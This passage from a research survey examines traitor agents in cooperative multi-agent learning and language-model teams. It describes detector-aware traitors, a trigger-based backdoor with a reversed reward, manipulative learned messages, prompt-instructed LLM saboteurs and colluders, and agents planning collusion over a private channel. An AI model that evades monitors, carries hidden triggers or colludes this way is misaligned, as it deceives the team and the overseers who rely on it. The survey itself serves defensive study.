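The detector-aware traitors did 12% to 39% less damage than traitors that ignored the detector, but were still fairly easy to detect. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can avoid detection.

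The last column doesn't fit that conclusion. In World Comm, random actions did about two-thirds of the trained traitor's damage with a detection AUC of only 0.677, yet the paper calls the loss of reward negligible. In both Tag and World Comm, random actions did about as much harm as the detector-aware traitor and were harder to detect. A traitor trained to evade the detector should do at least as well as one that acts at random, so training evidently missed better ways to cause damage without being detected. The trade-off between damage and stealth is therefore worse for the team than the results for these trained traitors suggest.

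### Finding compromised traffic lights

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looks for compromised agents in much larger teams. Each agent controls one traffic light in a simulated grid of 25 or 100 junctions. The agents use BayesG, an existing method for learning which neighbours to exchange information with. BARD-MARL analyses a recording of the agents' behaviour afterwards, so there are no detection delays to report, and it does not change their policies.

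BARD-MARL uses two kinds of evidence. The first comes from each agent's trajectory, the record of what it observed and did. The method sorts the observations into eight types of situation and draws a graph whose nodes are pairs of a situation and an action. Arrows show how often the agent went from one pair to the next. A light stuck on one setting produces a small, simple graph. The method also records statistics such as the agent's average reward and how often it repeats its most common action.

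The second kind of evidence is a trust statistic based on the learned communication. If an agent's policy uses its link to a neighbour with probability $q$, that link contributes

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.2} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.8},$$

which is zero when $q$ equals the expected value of 0.2 and about 1.15 when $q$ is 0.9. BARD-MARL adds this up over the agent's links and averages it over time. "Trust" is a slightly misleading name, because the statistic measures how the suspect uses its own links, not whether its neighbours believe it.

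The Isolation Forest algorithm then looks for unusual agents by splitting the agents into groups at random values of random features. An agent that ends up alone after a few splits counts as suspicious. Murimi tested three versions. One uses only trajectories, V1 averages the trajectory result with the trust statistic, and V2 gives all the features to a single Isolation Forest.

Two of the four attacks corrupted what the traffic lights observed, by inverting the reported queues or adding random noise. The other two controlled what the lights did, by keeping each compromised light on a fixed setting or switching several lights to the same setting. The best results came with 10% of the agents compromised. AUC here is the chance that a compromised agent ranks as more suspicious than a loyal one.

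| Agents | Attack | Version | AUC with 10% compromised | Average AUC over 10%, 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Observation flip | V1 | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| 25 | Coordinated | Trajectories only | 0.917 | 0.602 |
| 100 | Fixed setting | V2 | 0.982 | 0.905 |
| 100 | Coordinated | V2 | 0.982 | 0.889 |

These are the best combinations of attack and version, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which version to use. V1 did best against observation flips on the small grid, but it averaged 0.392 against coordinated attacks there, worse than guessing. Across all attacks, V2 averaged 0.581 with 25 agents and 0.727 with 100. The trust statistic alone averaged 0.340 on the large grid, which means loyal agents usually looked more suspicious than compromised ones.

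Murimi also gave the detector the fraction of agents that were compromised, and it flagged that fraction. A little over three-quarters of the flags were correct under the two attacks on 100 agents in the table, but only about half were correct for the two results with 25 agents.

None of the four attacks uses a trained traitor. The fixed and coordinated attacks come closest because they work through the agents' own actions, although the coordinated attack needs several traitors. A light with flipped or noisy observations is still running its loyal policy on bad data. The figures of 0.917 and 0.982 are therefore more relevant, but they are for rather crude sabotage. A trained traitor could keep changing its lights in response to traffic, but at the wrong moments, and its graph might look as complex as any other agent's.

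### Why most flags can be wrong

AUC doesn't depend on how rare traitors are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose one of 25 agents is a traitor, and the detector flags a traitor 80% of the time and a loyal agent 10% of the time. On average it raises 0.8 correct flags and $24 \times 0.1 = 2.4$ false ones, so only $0.8/3.2$, or one in four, of its flags are correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3.3% for half the flags to be correct. If only one episode in a hundred contains a traitor, about one in 300 of the original detector's flags is correct.

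Waiting for a second flag would help if errors were independent. The traitor would then be flagged twice 64% of the time and each loyal agent 1% of the time, so about 73% of double flags would be correct. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a loyal agent in an unusual position may look odd for many steps in a row.

A traitor can also put its teammates in unusual positions. The predictors were trained only on normal play, so loyal agents that respond to sabotage may look abnormal too. Both studies by Kazari and colleagues measured false alarms only in episodes without an attack, so their figures don't show how often a team under attack would flag a loyal agent.

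### What to do after a flag

Excluding a flagged agent leaves the team one member short, even when the flag is right. In the earlier invented example, a full team earns 20, a team with an idle member earns 14 and a team with a traitor earns 10. Excluding the traitor therefore raises the reward from 10 to 14, while excluding a loyal agent by mistake lowers it by about 6 and leaves the traitor in place. If one flag in four is right, exclusion changes the reward by $0.25 \times 4 - 0.75 \times 6 = -3.5$ on average. Exclusion raises the average reward only when the flag is more than 60% likely to be right.

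Excluding a traitor removes interference loss but not withdrawal loss. If the traitor was only refusing to help, excluding it gains the team nothing until a replacement arrives. The remaining agents also have to cope with being one short, and Lee and colleagues' ordinary QMIX teams did this badly.

In their tests, Kazari and colleagues count an attack as detected when any loyal agent flags the compromised agent, and they mention requiring several flags as an alternative. In a real team the traitor can raise flags too, so a rule that accepts any single flag would let it get loyal agents removed. Requiring flags from two agents would stop a lone traitor from doing this, as long as it couldn't make loyal agents look guilty to their teammates.

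A milder response is to leave the suspect in place and ignore its messages. Murimi tried this by cutting the communication links to flagged traffic lights. The method didn't meet its preset success criteria across all conditions, and under one random-noise attack it made traffic significantly worse. Even when the flag is correct, cutting the links only stops the bad information, since the compromised light still controls its junction. Sun and Wang likewise point out that screening messages can't undo the effects of a Byzantine agent's actions.

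The team can also adapt without formally labelling any agent a traitor. EIR-MAPPO's belief networks do this inside the policy, and *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach to a continuous range of possible attack goals. False alarms then do less harm, because an agent can rely a little less on a suspect without losing its help altogether.

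### Adapting to an insider that changes sides

Control theorists have studied adaptation with a simpler model of one decision maker working with one possible insider. *Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats* (2025) assumes that the insider has a fixed hidden goal. The decision maker adds small probing signals to its own actions, uses the results to estimate the goal, and counteracts it. *Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows the insider to switch between cooperative, selfish and hostile behaviour at unknown times.

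Their insider minimises a private cost plus a penalty,

$$\rho\,\|u_2 - u_2^*\|^2,$$

where $u_2$ is its action, $u_2^*$ is what a cooperative partner would do, and a larger $\rho$ means a more cautious insider. In the linear model that Xu and colleagues use, the insider's best action is a fixed linear function of the state $x$. The decision maker therefore faces a system of the form

$$\dot x = A_j x + B_1 u_1 + d_j,$$

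where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state and $u_1$ is the decision maker's own action. The matrix $B_1$ gives that action's effect, while $A_j$ and $d_j$ depend on the insider's current behaviour $j$. A change of sides looks like a change in how the machine responds to the controls.

The decision maker can learn its control rule without knowing the insider's goal or estimating these matrices. At regular intervals it adds some noise to its actions and records how the state responds. It uses this one batch of data to evaluate and improve the rule repeatedly until the rule settles, then follows that rule until the next round. If the insider switches during the recording, the data mix two kinds of behaviour, which biases the resulting rule, but the next recording without a switch corrects it.

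Xu and colleagues prove that the learned rule converges to the best one for each type of behaviour, provided the learning rounds are frequent enough. The proof needs several assumptions:

- both players see the whole state, the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic;
- the insider keeps each behaviour for a minimum time and switches only finitely often;
- successive behaviours aren't too different, so the old control rule keeps the system stable while the new one is learned;
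- the recorded data are varied enough to determine a unique answer.

The experiment simulated a lane change in which the leading car tries to stay 73 metres from another car, which either cooperates or tries to cause a collision. Against a hostile insider, the method's learned rule kept a safe distance, while the rule designed for a cooperative partner could let the gap shrink to zero. The distance also stayed safe when the insider switched between one cooperative and two hostile behaviours, each lasting at least 24 seconds. Learning rounds were 8 or 10 seconds apart.

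With the longer interval, the theorem allows more than ten seconds to pass after a switch before the best rule takes over. That delay worked in this simulation, but an insider could cause a real crash in less time. An insider that attacked in bursts of a few seconds would also violate the minimum-time assumption, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

The insider in this model chooses its behaviour against the decision maker's original cooperative rule and, unlike the traitors trained to evade Kazari and colleagues' detectors, doesn't respond to the countermeasures. Xu and colleagues suggest extending their method to larger teams, where the decision maker would also have to work out which member had changed.

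## Experiments with traitors present while the team is learning

A decision maker that keeps learning can recover after an insider turns hostile, as in Xu and colleagues' lane-change simulation. But a traitor can also shape what its teammates learn, so the harm can continue after the traitor is gone.

Suppose two foragers can lift a heavy item together for a reward of 10, or one of them can collect a light item alone for 2. One forager is a traitor that never lifts. Its loyal partner, which is still learning, finds that the heavy item always earns 0 and settles for the light one. If a willing forager then replaces the traitor, the loyal agent still heads for the light item and will never discover that it could earn 10 unless it occasionally tries the heavy one. An agent frozen after learning to lift the heavy item would have kept walking to it, earning nothing beside the traitor and 10 once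 the traitor was replaced.

Something similar may have happened to the StarCraft team that practised against three fixed outsiders and then played much worse without them.

A traitor can also corrupt the estimates that learners share with each other. Most work on traitors during training is about this.

### Learning by averaging with neighbours

Consensus learning has no central trainer. Each agent has a private reward, and the team's goal is to maximise the average of these rewards. Since no agent can see the others' rewards, each keeps its own estimate of the team's average reward and of the long-term value of each state. At every step, it adjusts these estimates slightly towards what it has just experienced, sends them to its neighbours in a communication network, and replaces them with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. It then uses the averaged estimates to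 improve its policy.

If we reduce the estimate to a single number $x_i$ for agent $i$, with private reward $r_i$, learning step $\alpha$ and averaging weights $c_{ij}$, the update is

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\big(x_j + \alpha\,(r_j - x_j)\big).$$

For example, three agents might receive rewards of 2, 4 and 9 and average their estimates with equal weights. If all three follow the rule, their estimates settle around 5, the true average, although no agent reveals its reward.

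### One agent that refuses to update

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studied a traitor that learns from its own reward and sends out its estimates as usual, but skips the averaging step and so ignores the other agents' estimates.

In the example, suppose the agent with reward 9 does this and reports 9 forever. Averaging pulls the other two agents' estimates towards 9 at every step, and only their own small learning steps pull them back. With $\alpha = 0.1$ they settle at 8, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ at about 8.88. Learning algorithms of this type usually shrink $\alpha$ towards zero so that the estimates stop fluctuating, but the averaging weights stay the same. The two loyal agents' estimates therefore converge to 9, whatever their own rewards are.

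Figura and colleagues prove this for the full algorithm with linear estimates. Every agent's estimates converge to those the traitor would have learned from its own reward alone, and the policies then settle at a local optimum for the traitor's goal. A larger team only slows this down. The traitor can also make up its reward, so it could in principle steer the team towards any goal the estimates can represent. But to sabotage the team as much as possible, it would need to know the other agents' goals, and their rewards are private.

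The simulation put five agents on a 6-by-6 grid, gave each its own target square, and penalised them for distance from their targets and for collisions. After 200 episodes without a traitor, all five had learned nearly optimal policies. With a traitor, only the traitor did well, and in the final positions shown it was the only one on its target. The traitor's reward depended almost entirely on its own position, and not on keeping the others from their targets. The loyal agents therefore learned an estimate of the "team" reward that gave them little incentive to move to any particular square.

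Removing the traitor doesn't fix this immediately. The two loyal agents in the small example should now agree on 3, the average of their own rewards. Halving their error takes about 69 steps with $\alpha = 0.01$, or about 6,900 if $\alpha$ has already shrunk to 0.0001.

### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

A common defence is the trimmed mean. An agent that expects at most $H$ traitors discards the $H$ highest and $H$ lowest values and averages the rest. For example, if the values are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100, and the 100 comes from a traitor, the plain average is 24. With $H = 1$, the agent discards 4 and 100, and the average of the rest is about 5.33.

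That is much better, but the four loyal values average 5, so the result is still off by 0.33. This is because trimming also removed the loyal 4. The traitor could have caused the same bias by reporting 6, which looks normal, while a report of 4 would have given 4.67. Trimming limits the bias per round, but the traitor can push in the same direction every round.

The bias can become worse when an estimate has several parameters. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three loyal agents and one traitor, all connected to each other. The loyal agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1, so the true averages are 2 and −2. Each agent stores two parameters, the estimate for state 0 and the change from state 0 to state 1. The traitor always reports 5 and −10. In the simulation,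 trimming each parameter separately led the loyal agents to an estimate above 3 for state 0, although none of them earned more than 3 there.

We can work out roughly why if the states are equally common, the learning steps are small, and each agent trims one value at each end of the four:

1. For the change between states, trimming removes the traitor's −10 and the highest loyal value. This parameter therefore follows the two loyal agents that earn least, and the estimate for state 1 settles at −2.5, the average of −3 and −2.
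2. For the state 0 parameter, trimming removes the traitor's 5 and the lowest loyal value, so this parameter follows the two that earn most. In state 1 those two earn −1.5 on average, which is 1 more than the estimate of −2.5, so every visit to state 1 pushes the parameter up.
3. Visits to state 0 pull it towards 2.5, the average of 2 and 3. The two forces balance when it is 1 too high, at 3.5.

Figura and colleagues therefore trim a different quantity. All the agents describe the current situation with the same list of features $f$, and an honest learning step can only move the parameters $\lambda$ along $f$, by an amount that depends on how wrong the agent's prediction was. Agent $i$ can recover that error from neighbour $j$'s message $\tilde\lambda^j$:

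$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{f^\top(\tilde\lambda^j - \lambda^i)}{\alpha\,\|f\|^2}.$$

The agent trims these single numbers and uses the average of the rest for its own update. Only one number from a traitor's message counts, however many parameters it sends, so the traitor can no longer push different parameters in different directions. In the two-state example, this removed the overestimate.

They prove that the loyal agents' policies converge near a local optimum if the traitor's policy eventually stops changing. How near is usually hard to determine. The optimum is also for a team that includes the traitor so, as with the two foragers, it may not be the best policy once the traitor is gone.

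The guarantee covers linear estimates. In the neural network version, the method applies only to the output layer. The hidden layers still use ordinary trimming, so they keep the weakness the method was meant to remove.

### Why sparse networks fail

Trimming also discards honest information, so the network needs enough links for the rest to get through. The usual condition for $H$ traitors is that the network is $(2H+1)$-robust, which means 3-robust for one traitor. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group.

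In a ring, each agent has only two neighbours. If it receives one value higher than its own and one lower, it discards both and so uses no information from other agents.

Having more neighbours doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there are two groups of five agents, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one member of the other. The first group currently agrees on 4 and the second on 6. Each agent in the first group receives four 4s and one 6, so it discards the 6 as a suspected lie. Agents in the second group discard the 4 for the same reason. The groups never agree, even though every agent has five neighbours and none has lied.

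A network of $n$ agents with every possible link is $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, so meeting the condition takes at least five agents for one traitor and at least nine for two. The four-agent example from Figura, Lin and colleagues is too small to meet it, but that doesn't cause the bias, since the three loyal agents agree with each other throughout. The condition ensures that loyal agents can reach agreement, but they may still agree on a wrong number.

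Checking whether a large network is $r$-robust is also difficult, because the problem is coNP-complete and no known method solves it efficiently for every network.

### Comparing copies of the same message

Two algorithms from 2026 compare copies of each message instead of trimming. Each agent sends its estimates to its neighbours, which pass them on. An agent therefore receives the same message by several routes of one or two links, and accepts it only if enough copies match exactly.

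Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, use this for agents that keep a table with one value per state and action. They assume that an attacker can corrupt up to $F$ links in each of the two rounds of communication. For $F = 1$, the numbers work out as follows:

- Seven routes carry an agent's value to a receiver.
- In the first round, corrupting one link affects messages in both directions, so at most two agents end up with a wrong copy. At least five still have the right one.
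- In the second round, the attacker can spoil one more copy on its way to the receiver. That leaves at least four correct copies and at most three false ones.
- The receiver accepts a value if it has at least four matching copies, so it always accepts the true value and never a false one.

In general, the threshold is $3F+1$ copies. Any two agents in the network must have either no routes between them or at least $6F+1$, and the pairs with at least $6F+1$ must link up the whole team. If a pair had fewer routes than that, but not zero, an attacker might get one agent to accept the other's messages but not the reverse, which would bias the average. Unlike robustness, these conditions are easy to check, in a number of operations that grows with the cube of the team size.

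Lee and Panagou prove that, under these conditions, every agent's table converges to the optimal values with probability 1, as it would without an attack. Earlier methods guaranteed only that the values would end up near the optimal ones.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to consensus learning with linear estimates of reward and value. The agents' parameters converge to the same limits as without an attack, though the policies may reach only a local optimum, as in ordinary training of this kind. $F$ is the maximum number of corrupted transmissions across both rounds, with each direction counted separately. With $F = 1$, three routes and two matching copies are enough.

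### What the simulations of these algorithms show

In the test of the table-based algorithm, ten robots had to learn which pair should do each of six consecutive tasks to minimize the total cost. In each communication round, the attacker replaced the messages on one random link with the value 10,000. The robots learned the best pair for all six tasks, but with an earlier trimming method they learned the wrong pair for four.

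This test was particularly hard for trimming. For any given pair, at most two of the ten robots have a nonzero cost, so the honest reports that matter most are outliers, which trimming tends to discard.

The network was also close to complete. Lee and Panagou's construction for ten agents and seven routes connects seven of the agents to all the others, which already uses 42 of the 45 possible links. The later algorithm needs 24 links for $F = 1$ and 35 for $F = 2$. Both versions send a lot of data, since an agent with nine neighbours may forward nine messages to each of them at every step.

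In the second simulation, ten agents learned to form a circle around a landmark, using small neural networks that the proof doesn't cover. The attacker altered one or two links connected to the first agent. Over 10,000 episodes and five random seeds, Lee and Panagou's method reached about the same reward as the team earned without an attack, while trimming and Figura, Lin and colleagues' method levelled off at lower rewards.

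### A traitor's own messages pass the check

Both new algorithms assume that every agent is honest and that only the links are under attack, so "fully Byzantine-resilient" in the titles does not cover traitor agents. The traitor that refuses to average sends the same estimates to all its neighbours, which pass them on unchanged. The receivers accept the estimates because every copy matches.

Comparing copies can expose a sender that tells different neighbours different things, but it can't show that a consistent message is true. Lee and Panagou state the restriction and point to an earlier proof that exact learning is generally impossible if the agents themselves can be Byzantine. The basic reason is that a traitor that invents a private reward and otherwise follows every rule sends the same messages as a loyal agent that really has that reward.

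The weaker guarantees of trimming and of Figura, Lin and colleagues' method are therefore more relevant to a traitor inside the team than the exact convergence of the 2026 algorithms. The simulations don't change this, because they test the older methods only against corrupted links, although those methods are meant to cope with dishonest agents.

In Sun and Wang's model with a central learner, the harm comes from the traitor's actions, which even a perfect message filter would not change.

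### A member with a hidden trigger

An attacker with access to training can also target only one member's policy. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) introduced a backdoor triggered by an enemy unit's movements. Fang and colleagues later developed this backdoor into BLAST.

In the StarCraft example, the enemy unit alternates between stepping west and east over five time steps. It stays almost level with the backdoored unit, and the horizontal distance between them alternates between about 8.9 and 6.2. The enemy is always within the backdoored unit's sight but just outside its firing range. Each position looks ordinary on its own, but the agent can recognise the sequence because its recurrent network retains information from earlier observations.

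While the attacker retrains the backdoored member, a set fraction of the practice episodes contains the trigger. Outside the attack period, the member earns the team's normal reward $R_t$. During the attack it earns a mixture of two rewards, one for changing its teammates' next actions, which BLAST kept, and

$$R_{\max} + R_{\min} - R_t.$$

If rewards range from 0 to 10, a step that earns the team 8 earns the backdoored member 2. This reverses the ranking of steps but keeps rewards in the same range as in normal play. Yu and colleagues chose this reward to limit the damage to the member's normal behaviour, since one network has to learn both roles. BLAST later replaced the reversed reward with a specific failure for the traitor to aim at.

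The backdoor had a reported attack success rate of 91.6% against teams trained with VDN and QMIX, while performance without the trigger changed by 3.7%. Some earlier backdoors needed access to every agent, or an extra network during play to decide when to attack. This one needs neither, so the finished model has the same structure as a clean one.

A traitor that sabotages the team only after a trigger is difficult to find before deployment. Test games look normal unless someone happens to perform the trigger, and a behaviour detector like that of Kazari and colleagues has nothing unusual to flag until the attack begins. It might still catch the traitor then, because the clean games it was trained on would not contain the sabotage. But if a traitor had sabotaged the team throughout training and was still present when the detector was trained, the detector could learn to classify the sabotage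 as normal.

### How this differs from attacking a frozen team

Although the backdoor enters during training, it resembles attacks on frozen teams more than consensus attacks. The loyal members don't learn from the backdoored agent, so their policies are still sound after someone replaces that agent.

| Attack | Are the loyal agents learning? | What the attacker corrupts | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
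| Traitor against a frozen team | No | The situations that teammates face | Loyal policies are unchanged |
| Backdoored member | No, they are frozen while the attacker retrains it | One member's policy | Loyal policies are unchanged |
| Member that refuses to average | Yes | Everyone's estimates, and through them everyone's policies | Loyal agents have to relearn |
| Corrupted links | Yes | The estimates that reach other agents | Loyal agents may have to relearn |

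The attacks also differ in how much preparation they need. A traitor against a frozen team needs long practice against its victims, and the backdoor needs a simulator and a round of retraining. The consensus traitor doesn't have to practise or know anything about its teammates' policies. It leaves out one step of the algorithm, and the loyal agents' own learning then causes the damage.

But this only works on teams that learn by averaging with their neighbours. The StarCraft teams in most of the other experiments learn with centralised training, so a member has no averaging step to skip. A traitor in such training could still distort the shared experience through its actions, like the forager that never lifts. The consensus experiments mainly test corrupted estimates, so they provide little evidence of how much harm that would do.

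## Experiments with traitors that act through messages

Agents that learn by averaging send each other estimates while they train. Many teams also exchange messages after deployment, because one agent often needs to know what another can see. A traitor in such a team can do harm through its messages alone, without moving.

### Signals that a team invents for itself

Designers of reinforcement learning teams often leave the agents to invent their own messages. Each agent's network outputs a list of numbers alongside its action, its teammates' networks take those numbers as input, and training adjusts both ends until the numbers help the team. One common design is the graph neural network, in which each agent adds up its neighbours' messages and combines the total with its own observation. In simplified form,

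$$h_i = \sigma\Big(W o_i + U\sum_j m_j\Big),$$

where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation, $m_j$ is the message from neighbour $j$, $W$ and $U$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The agent then chooses its action from $h_i$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that messages range from 0 to 1 and a drone turns back when they add up to more than 2. Four loyal neighbours send 0.3 each, for a total of 1.2. A fifth, the traitor, sends 0.9, which raises the total to 2.1 and makes the drone turn back. The traitor doesn't have to tamper with the drone's sensors. It uses the normal channel, and a loyal agent might have sent the same number in another situation. Since the numbers have no agreed meaning, the drone can't easily check whether the message was true.

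Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a single agent can learn to exploit a shared communication channel. They gave the agents separate rewards but kept one differentiable channel for all of them, so the training algorithm could calculate how a small change in a message would change what the receivers do. One self-interested agent learned to send highly manipulative messages and did significantly better than a cooperative team.

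That agent was pursuing its own reward, so any harm to the others was a by-product. A traitor trained to minimise the team's reward would presumably do more damage. But calculating a message's effect this way requires access to the receivers' networks, which is more than Li and colleagues' attacker had in its simulator.

### A defence that comes with a guarantee

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) limits what false messages can do by making the agent decide many times, each time with only a few of the messages:

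1. During training, the agent sees only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step, so it learns to act on a small sample.
2. After deployment, it runs the same policy on every possible group of $k$ messages and gets a proposed action from each.
3. It takes the action that most groups propose. If actions are continuous, such as motor forces, it takes the median proposal.

The protection comes from counting. In a team of $N$ agents, each one receives $N-1$ messages. If $C$ of them are false, the median is safe as long as more than half of the groups contain no false message:

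$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The median then has to lie between the lowest and highest proposals from clean groups, whatever the traitors send. For a team of ten, the condition works out as follows:

| Messages per decision | Possible groups | False messages tolerated, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| 2 | 36 | 2 (22%) |
| 3 | 84 | 1 (11%) |
| 4 | 126 | 1 (11%) |
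| 5 | 126 | 0 |

In a very large team, the tolerated share approaches $1 - 2^{-1/k}$, which is 50% for one message per decision, 29% for two and 13% for five. This protection therefore requires the agent to ignore most of its teammates' messages each time it decides.

Voting needs more agreement than the median does. With two messages per decision and two false messages, 15 of the 36 groups contain a false one. An action with more than 15 votes must have a vote from at least one clean group. But if the 21 clean groups split evenly between three actions, each gets only seven votes, and the traitors can win with 15.

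Even when the guarantee holds, it only ensures that the agent acts much as it would have on a small sample of honest messages, which could still be a bad decision. The method can't tell whether a message that disagrees with the rest is a lie or correct information that only one agent has. Suppose one loyal scout has seen an obstacle that nobody else can see. With two messages per decision, the scout's warning appears in only 8 of the 36 groups, so the other 28 outvote it.

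### One saboteur in a discussion

Most recent experiments with deceptive messages use teams of language-model agents. The agents write to each other in ordinary language for a few rounds, and the team often chooses its answer by vote. The experimenter usually creates a traitor just by adding an instruction to one agent's prompt.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) used two exercises from research on human teams, in which a group ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. They gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. The other agents had only their general knowledge. The agents were fairly small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

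The saboteur made little difference in either exercise, at any team size tested. Pappu and colleagues suggest that language models tend to compromise, so the discussion waters down any extreme opinion. This tendency hurts the team when the extreme opinion is right. In separate runs of the yacht exercise, one agent had the Coast Guard's own reasoning, but the team's error was 55.6% higher than that agent's error alone. Telling the other agents who the expert was didn't help, and the team's error was then 58.6% higher than the expert's.

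The ranking task also makes dilution easy. Suppose three loyal agents give the correct ranking, the saboteur gives it in reverse, and the team averages the positions. An item whose true place is $r$ ends up at

$$0.75\,r + 0.25\,(16 - r) = 0.5\,r + 4.$$

Sorting the items by this number still gives the correct order. The saboteur has only brought the items' numbers closer together, which makes honest mistakes more likely to change the order. With two saboteurs out of four, every item averages 8, so the ranking is useless.

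The experiment had only three runs per condition in the yacht exercise, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pappu and colleagues also studied compromise in conversations that included an expert, and they offer the link to sabotage as a hypothesis.

### Saboteurs that back each other up

In the GroupGuard experiments, Tao and colleagues put two attackers in a team of five and gave the team questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. Colluding attackers followed one of three scripts, in which they endorsed each other's claims and questioned anyone who disagreed, ganged up on one loyal agent, or rejected everything the other agents said. For comparison, two attackers worked separately, either by stating false facts with confidence or by adopting a disruptive personality.

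Attackers who colluded misled the team more often than separate attackers did with all three language models tested. With the best script of each kind, the average share of questions on which they misled the team rose from 31.6% to 46.4% with DeepSeek-V3.1, from 32.8% to 52.0% with Qwen3-32B, and from 47.4% to 54.4% with Qwen3-235B. The separate attackers had quite different instructions, though, so some of the gap may come from better-written scripts rather than from collusion.

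*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also used two attackers in a team of five and tested GroupGuard's kind of collusion on 400 questions from each of three collections. Collusion raised the average attack success only from 61.4% to 64.2%, and it did slightly worse than separate attackers in three of the nine combinations of model and question set.

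Their own attack adapts as the discussion goes on. Each attacker reads what its ally said in the last round, and a language model judges whether the ally's argument is strong. If so, the attacker endorses that argument. Otherwise, the attacker tries a new one. The table shows how often the team gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer, first with separate attackers and then with adaptive ones.

| Questions | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5-Nano | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
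|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 21.50% → 24.25% | 43.75% → 59.00% | 66.00% → 69.00% |
| Common sense | 39.50% → 41.25% | 81.50% → 90.25% | 80.50% → 81.75% |
| Logic | 47.00% → 53.25% | 78.50% → 91.25% | 94.50% → 94.75% |

In every cell, the adaptive attack beat two attackers who ignored each other, by 5.8 percentage points on average, but several of the gaps are too small to mean much with 400 questions. Success rates varied more between cells, with the separate attackers succeeding from 21.5% to 94.5% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

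### Why one study found dilution and the others found damage

These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because Pappu and colleagues compared one saboteur with none, while the other two studies compared two cooperating attackers with two acting separately. Collusion can't be the main reason for the difference, because Luo and colleagues' attackers did a lot of damage without it.

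The number of traitors probably matters more. One traitor in a team of four has to persuade two loyal agents to get a majority, while two traitors in a team of five need to persuade only one. If the three loyal agents disagree, the two traitors may not need to persuade any of them.

The damage a saboteur does also depends on the task. In a ranking task, a team can compromise with the saboteur on where to place a first-aid kit and lose only a few points, but a multiple-choice question allows no compromise between answers A and D. The ability of the loyal agents matters as well, since an agent that already knows the answer is hard to talk out of it. None of these studies changes one factor at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

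The evidence on team structure is mixed. In Tao and colleagues' tests, attackers did best when every agent could talk to every other, with a success rate of up to 57.2%, but they still managed more than 43% in sparser networks. In a different experiment, on scheduling meetings, short paths between agents helped the loyal ones. Attackers claimed that various colleagues were away all week. In complete and star networks, where any two agents are at most two links apart, the others often rejected the claim because they could check it with agents close by. Short paths may help defenders when somebody on the team knows the truth and attackers when nobody is sure.

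### Measuring collusion by what it costs the team

The scheduling experiment comes from Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for testing whether members of a language-model team collude. Their agents first talk, then each makes its choices, such as which software ticket to take. Each task has an explicit score $F$ for the whole team's choices, so the harm is easy to define. If $x^*$ is the best joint choice and $\tilde x$ is what the team actually chose, the regret is

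$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde x).$$

Nakamura and colleagues also run a control team without collusion, because honest language models don't divide work perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best division of tickets is worth 100 and a team with two colluders achieves 85, a regret of 15. If the same team achieves 90 without collusion, the colluders caused only 5 of those 15 points.

They also measure who benefits. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing its choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the colluders. If the others could each have earned 3 more and the colluders 1 more, the advantage is 2.

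A traitor like those in the earlier experiments would do badly on that measure, because its goal is for the team to lose, regardless of its own share. Nakamura and colleagues tested this kind of saboteur in a simulated hospital, where department agents schedule patients and one agent supplies equipment to all of them. When the coalition included the supplier, self-sacrificing sabotage raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for a normal team. Coalitions of department agents reached 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models but only 0.07 with Kimi-K2. The damage depended on which members turned traitor, as it did in Li, Mao and colleagues' battles.

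### Agents that plan to collude but don't do it

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They assigned no traitors and did not hint that the two should use the channel against the others. They repeated this with 19 language models, and another language model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

The private channel raised this score by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Its effect on the coalition advantage was 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may have had no effect on what the agents did. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more models about a third of the time.

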